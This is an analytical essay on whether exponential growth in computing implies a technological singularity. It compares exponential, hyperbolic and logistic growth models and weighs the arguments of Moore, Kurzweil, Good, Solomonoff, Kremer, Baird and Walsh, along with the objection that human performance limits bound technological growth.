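# Does exponential growth in technology imply a singularity, and do human performance limits bound it?

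## Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth, and what "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee or control. Many who expect it argue from the history of computing. Computing power has doubled at a roughly steady rate for decades, and a curve that keeps doubling looks as if it must become nearly vertical. Some object that human ability on complex tasks levels off, so the technology humans make should level off too. Others reply that limits on people are poor evidence about machines. All of them reason from the shape of a curve, and they disagree in large part because they have different curves in mind.

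### Moore's law

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one integrated circuit to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components lowers the cost of each one until too many circuits come out faulty. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the lowest-cost number at 50 and observed that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much over the next ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. The evidence was thin, as Moore had drawn his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975, with newer data, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version people now call Moore's law.

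The forecast has matched the data closely, partly because the industry adopted it as a target, though nothing in physics required it to come true. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives the average microprocessor 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which is nearly 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every 2.03 years.

Writers also use "Moore's law" loosely for any steady doubling in computing, so the doubling time depends on what they count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, though it barely rose until mid-2024. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the processors that do most of the world's AI work doubled their speed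 at 16-bit arithmetic every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. The post *the pace of progress 4 years later*, in which a writer on the forum LessWrong reviews their earlier forecasts, concedes that transistor density has fallen below its old trend. Claims that Moore's law is dying and that computing is advancing quickly can therefore both be right.

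### Three growth equations

Let A be the level of some technology and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. Most of the argument about the singularity is over which of three equations describes dA/dt.

- Exponential growth: dA/dt = rA
- Hyperbolic growth: dA/dt = gA^φ, with φ greater than 1
- Logistic growth: dA/dt = cA(K − A)

In exponential growth, the level of technology, A, rises at a speed proportional to its current value. Ten times as much technology grows ten times as fast, so the percentage growth rate, r, stays constant, and so does the doubling time, which is about 0.69/r. For a doubling every two years, r is about 0.35 per year. A eventually passes any given level, but it is finite on every date.

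If A is raised to a power φ above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Mathematicians call the end of those four years a finite-time singularity, and on a graph it is a vertical asymptote. Any φ above 1 produces such a date, though it can be distant. With g = 1/4 and A starting at 1, the singularity is four years away for φ = 2 and forty years away for φ = 1.1.

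In the logistic equation, growth is proportional to A multiplied by the room left below a ceiling, K. While A is small, that room hardly changes and growth is close to exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms when A reaches half of K, then slows as A approaches K, producing an S-curve. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies the equation to knowledge. If the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, K is that number, and each new fact is harder to find than the last.

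An exponential and a hyperbola that both start at 1 and double in the first two years end up far apart.

| Years (t) | Exponential, 2^(t/2) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |

For the first two years the exponential is slightly ahead of the hyperbolic curve (1.41 against 1.33 at the end of year one). Someone with only those two years of data, and ordinary measurement error, would have a hard time telling the two curves apart. A logistic curve would fit as well. One that starts at 1 under a ceiling of 100, with almost the same initial growth rate as the exponential, reaches 1.98 after two years and 3.9 after four. The effect of the ceiling takes much longer to show. After twenty years the exponential has reached 1,024 and the logistic 91.

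Moore's law does not imply a vertical asymptote, because a quantity with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite in finite time. An asymptote would require the growth rate to keep rising, and to rise fast enough.

"Fast enough" matters because some growth outruns every exponential and still stays finite. In Sandberg's first example, the speed of growth is A(1 + log A), which produces an exponential inside an exponential. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but A never becomes infinite at a finite time. In his second, the logarithm is squared, so the speed is A(1 + (log A)²), and A goes to infinity at t = π/2, about 1.57 units of time after the start.

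Some economists reject growth models that produce an infinity. Sandberg discusses two who argue that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, which excludes φ above 1, and that knowledge cannot have started from zero at a definite past date, which excludes φ below 1. That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg thinks this standard is too strict for a simplified model, which doesn't need to hold for all time, and his position seems the better one. A hyperbola can describe the past and the near future well and then stop applying. For example, several authors found that world population roughly followed a hyperbolic curve until about 1970, after which it fell below the curve. Sandberg compares this to gravity, where infinities in the equations mark the limit of the theory's range. An infinity in a growth model is likewise a sign that something outside the model, such as a shortage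 of resources or a new kind of growth, will take over before that date, though the equation can't be used to predict which.

### Why the curve always looks vertical now

On a graph with an ordinary axis, the curve of a quantity that doubles every two years stays close to the bottom for most of its length and rises steeply near the right-hand edge. Ten years before the end, or five doublings back, the quantity was 1/32 of its final value, about 3 per cent. Twenty years before the end, it was about a thousandth.

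That arithmetic doesn't depend on the date on which the plot ends. A graph that stops in 1991 appears to shoot up in the late 1980s, but when the same data are extended to 2021, the late 1980s look flat. Kevin Kelly made this point on his site The Technium, writing that the moment at which an exponential seems to rise to infinity is always "just about now".

A logarithmic axis removes the illusion. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much space as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that Moore drew his original graph this way. On the same axis, a hyperbola bends upwards and a logistic curve flattens, so a logarithmic plot is the place to look for evidence of either. A straight stretch does not settle which kind of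 growth it is, for the same reason that two years of data could not.

It also follows that an exponential has no "knee" where slow growth turns into explosive growth. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has written as though it does, but the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) points out that the knee moves when you replot the curve at another scale. Waiting another ten years multiplies every value of 2^(t/2) by 32, so each stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. Particular dates can still matter, for example the year in which computers become cheap enough for some important job. But such a date matters because of what the job requires, and that requirement needs a separate argument.

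### What people mean by "singularity"

In the mathematical sense described above, a singularity is a point where a quantity in an equation goes to infinity. Writers on technology use the word more broadly. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching a singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its modern form in 1993. He expected people to build intelligence greater than their own, and compared the change to the gap between humans and the lower animals.

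On this reading, the singularity is a limit on how far ahead people can predict. It does not require infinite growth. Even modest growth would be enough if the thing growing passed beyond human understanding.

Other writers use "singularity" to mean only very fast change. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he described it as part of one continuing exponential without a decisive tipping point. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity and 2^t does not, yet many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. Walsh accepts their usage for the sake of argument. He disputes the idea of a self-improving machine whose intelligence grows exponentially, not one whose intelligence becomes infinite.

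Sandberg's survey finds nine meanings in the literature. The right-hand column here gives the kind of growth each would need.

| Meaning | What happens | Growth it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Exponential is enough |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
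| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes to exist | Any growth that passes the human level |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next | None in particular |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old one | None in particular |
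| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | Usually faster than exponential, up to the crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes from speeding up to slowing down | Logistic |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity at a finite date | A finite-time singularity |

Sandberg thinks three clusters of meanings matter most: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion (I. J. Good's phrase, from 1965) that leads to superintelligence. Few people, if any, defend the idea of infinite progress, but he complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

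One definition in the table places the singularity at the midpoint of the S-curve, so somebody who believes that technology is about to flatten could consistently say that the singularity is here. Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. In a model that Sandberg credits to a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start while human intelligence stays constant. Observers notice little until machine intelligence crosses the narrow human range, and then the change looks sudden.

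### Three kinds of human performance curve

The objection from human limits also involves a curve, and here too people often leave the horizontal axis unstated. Mental multiplication, for example, can produce three different curves. When someone practises on three-digit numbers, their speed plotted against practice rises quickly at first and then slowly, until more practice brings almost nothing. If the same person is given longer and longer numbers, the share of correct answers plotted against difficulty falls, perhaps gently for a while and then steeply. This is a reliability curve when task length is the measure of difficulty. If the whole population is tested every ten years for a century, the average can be plotted against calendar time.

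The three can behave differently. Walsh's paper gives the Flynn effect as an example of the last kind. This is the slow rise in raw IQ scores over the past century, which the usual scoring hides by resetting the average. He contrasts it with practice, because people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. A person can therefore move up a practice curve in weeks while the population's curve over calendar time barely rises.

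Moore's law describes growth over calendar time, whereas "human ability levels off" usually refers to how performance changes with practice or task difficulty. To conclude from this that technology will level off in future decades, an argument has to connect practice or difficulty to time. It might hold, for instance, that each advance in technology is a harder problem than the last, so researchers' performance falls as the years go by. That could be true, but it is a claim about research that plots of individual performance don't show.

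Even if human performance stayed constant over time, that alone would not rule out exponential growth in technology. Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a fixed number of people, working without help from computers, add to the world's knowledge at a constant rate. Each addition multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. Computer speed therefore doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law, even though the people never get better at research. Moravec came to think that this link between knowledge and speed was far too generous, but the model is internally consistent.

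## The case that technological growth leads to a singularity

The simplest argument for a singularity relies on the shape of a graph. Computing power is rising ever more steeply, so the curve must soon become vertical. The American historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly at the start of the twentieth century. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he began with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, generalised it into a "Law of Acceleration", and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

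Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argues in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of four sceptical blog posts, that exponential growth does not imply a singularity. Computing grows in the same way as a bank account that pays 1 per cent a year, only much faster, and Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect its doubling time to shrink to zero. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, though historical data give some grounds to dispute this.

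Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, objects to the predicted infinity on much the same grounds as Sandberg's comparison with gravity. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, recalls an early model of the atom in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculations showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would be infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut thinks predictions of a technological singularity deserve the same response. His warning applies to hyperbolic models but not to Moore's law, his own example of a technology curve.

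Even a finite extrapolation needs some explanation of what drives the trend. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives an example in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). People could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain–machine interface in 2002, and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts argued that if this trend continued, the connection would be as fast as speech by 2020. They ignored the intense concentration that each bit required, which faster electronics would not reduce.

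Anyone arguing that steep growth leads to a singularity must therefore explain why the growth rate itself would keep rising. Kurzweil looks for the reason in the history of technology as a whole. Others look to machines that do research, or to the way population and invention have increased each other since prehistory.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepted that each particular technology follows an S-curve. He wrote that Moore's law was one of these and would end by 2019, when the features on a chip would be a few atoms wide. But he argued that when one method reaches its limits, engineers move to another, and the combined curve keeps rising. He counted five such methods in computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional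 circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

A chain of S-curves could just as well add up to an ordinary exponential. As evidence that the growth rate itself was rising, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic axis, and the line bent upwards. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

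His explanation is a small model. Computer power, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a speed proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. With nothing else in the model, W grows at a speed proportional to itself, which is plain exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, so that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to N times V. The percentage growth rate is now proportional to N, and so it rises exponentially too. He calls the result double exponential growth. (The final formula in the essay actually simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower, but the equations he starts from do have a double exponential as their solution.)

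The acceleration in this model comes entirely from growth in spending, which the model takes as given. If spending levels off, the growth rate stops rising and the model returns to something like Moore's law.

Nor does it reach infinity. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his machines is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

and one can work out the doubling time from it for any year. It is about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000, eight months in 2045 and four months in 2100. The doubling time never gets to zero, and the curve does nothing unusual in the 2040s. Kurzweil says as much himself: growth rates "remain finite", and the singularity is the stretch in which growth is so fast that to present-day humans it looks like a break.

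His dates therefore mark when computing passes some threshold. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion human brains around 2049. He conceded that hardware alone would not produce human-level ability, and counted on engineers to create the software by copying the brain's design. He has kept to similar dates since. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he forecasts AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a merger of humans with machines that multiplies human intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

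The fitted curve has a doubling time of about eleven months by 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different machines and count different operations, but the evidence looks more like continued exponential growth than a rising growth rate.

### The charge of selected milestones

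Kurzweil extends the law beyond computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a major change took only a century or two. He estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

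The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a program-controlled computer about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled machine followed a century later, and the World Wide Web came half a century after that. If the gaps keep halving, they shrink to nothing between 2030 and 2040. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, he did the same for 40,000 years of human history. He found that the main chapters of the history books match intervals that halve each time, give or take 10 per cent, and converge around 2040.

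He then raised a doubt about his own finding, which was that people and history books may give the same space to longer and longer periods as they go further back. If a book has one chapter on the past 20 years, one on the 40 years before that, and one on the 80 before those, its chapter headings will crowd together towards the present whatever happened in those years. A chronicler who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found history converging a little after 1500. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits Schmidhuber with this warning about data selection when discussing Kurzweil's many exponential and "singular" plots.

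Kurzweil answered a version of the charge when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he replied that adding more points made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier imagined that some calculating device from around 1901 had better price-performance than the machines of 2001. That is a good answer for computers, because anyone can look up another machine, work out its speed per dollar and see where it falls. It is a much weaker answer for the history of life and civilisation, where no such measure exists and the evidence is somebody's judgement about which events were important. Theodore Modis, who has tested the milestone lists, argues in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the most important events would survive the passage of time, though he grants some truth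 to the worry about memory.

Nordmann gets a different result from a different list. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann was born in 1956 and could think of little comparable in his own life apart from computing and reproductive medicine. One family's experience can't show that progress slowed, but a list of milestones is weak evidence for acceleration if it can support either conclusion depending on what its author counts as important. The data on the 49 computers are better evidence, but only about computers.

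### Machines that do the research

Another argument does not rely on a historical pattern. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

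Good's argument does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the improvements could shrink. Suppose each improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but their total never exceeds twice the first. Hutter follows the philosopher David Chalmers in counting diminishing returns and limits to intelligence itself among the obstacles. Good's argument also leaves open how fast any of this would happen. That depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes and which Toby Ord has studied.

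Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the feedback into equations. Ray Solomonoff was a researcher in machine learning, and he began with his own profession. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with humans and machines counted together and the starting size set at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Then:

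- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation has the community growing by however much machine labour the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers at work on it. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years with the human community alone, which makes A about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

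dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Since c is squared, this closely resembles hyperbolic growth with φ = 2, and c goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff set R = 1 as the level at which a year's spending, at the starting price, buys the equivalent of the whole human community. He calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.6 years at that level and after 11 years at a tenth of it. At a hundredth, it would take 21.5 years, less than five times as long as at R = 1.

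He also estimated that the infinity would occur in the mid-2030s. Hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, his generous figure for a machine community as large as the human one, would cost $100 billion. If the price kept halving for forty years, they would cost $100 million by about 2025. His date assumes spending of $10 million a year from then on.

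Hutter calls this reasoning "Solomonoff's law" and quotes a simpler version, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, that leaves out money. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of research, and AI systems running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed reaches infinity after four years, as in the φ = 2 series.

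If that is right, as Hutter points out, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, with progress speeding up rather than slowing down as people usually expect. Progress would speed up on the calendar because it stayed regular in researchers' time. The argument depends on whether computing power doubles every two years of researchers' work or every two calendar years. Past data cannot easily separate the two, because the researchers have always been people who think at the same speed. The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.

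Yudkowsky's version makes another assumption favorable to a singularity, that research speeds up exactly as much as computers do. Moravec's early model gave Moore's law when people did the research. If computers do it instead, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, because knowledge then accumulates at a rate proportional to their speed. The link it assumed between knowledge and speed was even more favorable to a singularity, but in an exchange with Kurzweil, Moravec found that a much weaker speed-up is enough.

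Yudkowsky's series can still lead to a singularity when faster computers speed up research only slightly. Suppose that each doubling of computer speed makes research 7 per cent faster. Each doubling then takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before: 2 years, 1.87, 1.74 and so on. The first ten doublings take about 15 years, compared with 20 under Moore's law, and infinitely many more occur in about the next 15.

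Any constant percentage speed-up per doubling would lead to a singularity, though a smaller one would take longer. A speed-up that fades might not be enough. If successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, two-thirds of a year, half a year and so on, the total time is infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential never reaches infinity for this reason. Rising difficulty could also cancel the speed-up. If each doubling took 7 per cent more work than the one before, the machines in the example would only keep pace with Moore's law. In Yudkowsky's original version, the work would have to double each time to have this effect.

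### Population and invention since prehistory

These models describe machines that did not exist at the time, but the economist Michael Kremer found the same kind of feedback in the past. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the observation that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

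Kremer added Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. When people invent a better way to farm, their numbers grow until income per head returns to its previous level. Population therefore rises in step with technology, and its growth rate must also be proportional to its size, so a population that doubles grows at twice the percentage rate. This again gives the hyperbolic equation with φ = 2.

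Kremer tested his model on population estimates that go back a million years. The last column of the table divides the growth rate by the population in billions. This ratio would be constant if his model were exactly right, whereas exponential growth would keep the growth rate itself, in the third column, constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year (%) | Growth rate per billion people |
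|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

The growth rate rose nearly 7,000-fold between the first row and 1960, while the last column varies by a factor of about eight over the same rows. That is a loose fit by the standards of physics, and the early figures are rough estimates. Growth also stopped or reversed in some periods, such as the century of the Black Death. Still, the growth rate clearly was not constant over this period.

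Kremer also finds that, among societies that had no technological contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population. The result doesn't depend much on how much existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. In an extreme variant of the model, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so past discoveries don't speed up later ones. The population growth rate is then proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of population. This dependence on population is weaker, but it still produces an infinity at a finite date, because a growing population keeps adding inventors.

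Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then slowed, so population fell below the hyperbolic curve that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted in 1960 and did not go to infinity as the curve projected. Kremer's model also produces this slowdown if population adjusts slowly, so that incomes can rise, and if population growth falls at high incomes. Technology kept improving, but population no longer grew in proportion. Under Solomonoff's first equation, better technology would again lead to more researchers, because money would buy artificial ones directly and would buy more of them as computing got cheaper. Population history can't settle whether machines can replace people in this way.

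In a comment on Felten's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed Felten's claim that virtually nothing in the human world grows super-exponentially. He agreed that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but said that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 per cent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. He did not expect growth rates to rise forever, since resources are limited and progress will almost certainly slow at some point. He asked whether growth could reach 10 or 100 per cent a year before then. He thought most people would call such a rise a singularity.

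Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow historical point. But the record is a weaker guide to what comes next, because seventy years of roughly steady growth could be a pause in a long acceleration or the end of one. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, also reads the past as a series of jumps rather than a smooth hyperbola. In his figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size, perhaps from superhuman AI, would bring a doubling every month or even every week. Growth within each period is exponential, so nothing becomes infinite at any date. However, two past jumps are very little to base a forecast on.

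### How far the curve has to hold

These defenders claim that an equation which has fitted growth over many orders of magnitude will keep fitting for a few more. None of them expects an actual infinity. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he said the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but adds that present computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would transform the world anyway.

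Solomonoff thought it very likely that his community of researchers would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before his equation reaches infinity. In that equation, tenfold growth comes about 14 months before the end, when the cost of computing is halving every five months. Hundredfold growth comes only in the last six weeks, when the cost is halving every two weeks and engineers would have to design, manufacture and install new hardware at that pace. Tenfold growth would be much less demanding, and it would still mean computing that improves ten times as fast as it did in 1985.

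## The case that technology will flatten as human ability does

Many sceptics expect human limits to slow technology long before the final weeks of Solomonoff's projection, because human performance levels off in every other difficult activity. Their argument has two versions, which writers often treat as one.

The version by analogy is short:

1. People who take up a complex task improve quickly at first, then slowly, then hardly at all.
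2. Developing technology is a complex task.
3. Technology will therefore improve quickly, then slowly, then hardly at all.

The version by dependence takes more steps:

1. People make technology, and each advance requires somebody to understand earlier work and add to it.
2. Human intelligence has limits, which move slowly if they move at all.
3. Each advance is harder than the ones before it.
4. Sooner or later the next advance will therefore be too hard for people, or so hard that progress slows to a crawl.

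The analogy doesn't explain why the two curves should match. Whatever flattens the progress of someone learning to juggle may have no counterpart in the semiconductor industry. The dependence version offers an explanation, so it is the more serious argument. But it needs its third step, because if advances never got harder, people of fixed ability could keep Moore's law going, as they do in Moravec's early model.

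### People as the source of technology

The physicist Christopher Baird (2013) defends the dependence version in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, arguing that new ideas come from people, not from processing power. An architect whose computer becomes twice as fast does not design a bridge twice as strong. A simulated wind tunnel saves an aircraft designer from building hundreds of prototypes, but people first had to discover the laws of aerodynamics and put them into the program.

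Baird compares advances to apples on a tall tree, where people pick the low ones first. Almost anyone who has finished high school can use Newton's law of gravity, but many people with physics doctorates can't use Einstein's century-old equations for it. A better theory than Einstein's would have to come from someone who had mastered his. Researchers cope by specialising more narrowly and working in larger groups, such as the thousands of scientists who found the Higgs boson. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called a similar difficulty the "complexity brake".

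Baird expects technology to "continue to advance steadily", with each discovery requiring more money, effort and years of education than the last. He is predicting diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than that technology will reach a ceiling.

As evidence he cites American patents, which fell from about 350 a year per million people in 1915 to 250 in 1995. The figures fit his picture of individuals finding it harder to invent. But the population of the United States grew from roughly 100 million to 266 million over those years, so the yearly total rose from about 35,000 patents to about 66,000. The average American invented less while the country invented more. For the growth of technology the total matters more, since everyone can use an invention whoever made it, as Kremer assumed in his model of population. (A patent is also an odd unit of progress, because a new hinge and the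 transistor each count as one.)

The dependence version also requires that machines can't do the inventing. Baird says that a computer "can't do anything new", and that if it does something clever, a clever person designed it to. That was a fair description of most software in 2013, but it is a claim about how people build computers, and it doesn't follow from the limits of human intelligence.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

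Walsh disputes a different idea, that machines will become more intelligent because their hardware keeps getting faster. Adapting a remark of Vinge's, he replies that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training, and he sees no clear reason to think a higher clock speed could replace them.

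This argument works well against anyone who expects intelligence to appear once computers are fast enough, but less well against Yudkowsky's series, in which AI systems take over the research before they speed up. A dog that thought faster still couldn't do physics, but a physicist who thought twice as fast could probably do more of it, though how much more would depend on how long the experiments take.

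Walsh thinks a better argument is that getting good at a task differs from getting better at learning. By 2016 deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, had greatly improved speech recognition. But recognising speech did not improve deep learning itself, and researchers had to work out each improvement to the algorithms. He adds that learning algorithms often reach a limit on a particular task that no amount of tuning will overcome. His examples, drawn from the systems of that time, are a reason to doubt that self-improvement comes automatically with skill, but they can't show that no machine will ever improve itself.

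He also expects limits that would apply to any mind. Some come from physics. Others might emerge from complexity itself, as with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Others come from the mathematics of computation. Suppose a planner faces n yes-or-no decisions, and no method works better than trying every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra decision doubles the work. If computers double in speed every two years, the number of decisions the planner can handle in a given time grows by only one every two years, so it grows linearly while speed grows exponentially.

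Many real problems are easier than the worst case. Walsh accepts that AI's shortcuts often work well in practice on problems whose worst cases are hopeless, but he expects the shortcuts to have limits too.

These arguments don't put the ceiling at the human level, and Walsh doesn't claim that they do. In 2016 he predicted machines more intelligent than people within 30 or 40 years. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that the maximum is far above it. He does reject the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. His doubts about speed and self-improvement can support the view that technology will flatten because human ability does, but his conclusion doesn't support it.

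### Machines that learn from people

Human limits might also constrain machines through what the machines learn. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicts that the growth of AI will turn logistic at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". It argues that chips are improving more slowly, and that better algorithms can make up for this for a while, but the largest savings tend to come early. Sorting algorithms, for instance, improved greatly between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, but only slightly since. The post also argues that neither chips nor algorithms help much without new data. A person with an IQ of 150 who grew up in a rainforest, for example, would become very good at identifying plants, but would not suddenly discover quantum physics.

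AI systems have already learned from much of what people have written. By the post's guess, they have used a tenth of all books and the internet. The post also says that each equal improvement needs exponentially more data. If an improvement takes ten times the data, the remaining nine-tenths of human writing would allow only one more, about as large as the improvement from using 1 per cent to using 10 per cent. This conclusion is not very sensitive to the guess. If the systems had used only a hundredth, two such improvements would remain.

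After that, machines would have to find new knowledge, which usually means doing experiments. Programs for chess and Go produced their own knowledge by playing millions of simulated games, which worked because a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one. A simulation of the rest of the world contains only what its makers already know. An AI could run many experiments in parallel through copies of itself, but each copy would still have to wait for its measurements. The writer concludes that the upper limit for AI is probably a very intelligent person who has all human knowledge.

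Even a machine limited to what people have written down could know far more than any individual, since nobody comes close to knowing all of it. The argument also combines two limits that behave differently. Human writing limits a machine only for as long as the machine learns mainly from it. Slow experiments hold back humans and machines alike, because that limit comes from the world and not from the human brain.

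Readers of the post disputed the height of the ceiling more than its existence. One replied that the figures on data describe a particular kind of algorithm, and that better ones must be possible because people learn from far less data. The same reader pointed out that neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, and also expected an S-curve, but one that tops out at "far stronger than human level". The writer answered that evolution may have partly trained the brain before birth, which would make the brain weaker evidence that anything can learn so quickly from scratch. That is a reasonable answer about data, but it doesn't explain why the curve would top out at human level.

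Another reader responded to the rainforest example by pointing out that humanity did get from identifying plants to quantum physics, in small steps over many generations, as the population grew and each generation built on what the last one knew. This reader still agreed with the post's main point, because an exponentially improving AI would have to collect information from the outside world exponentially faster, and neither the reader nor the post's author could think of a way to do that.

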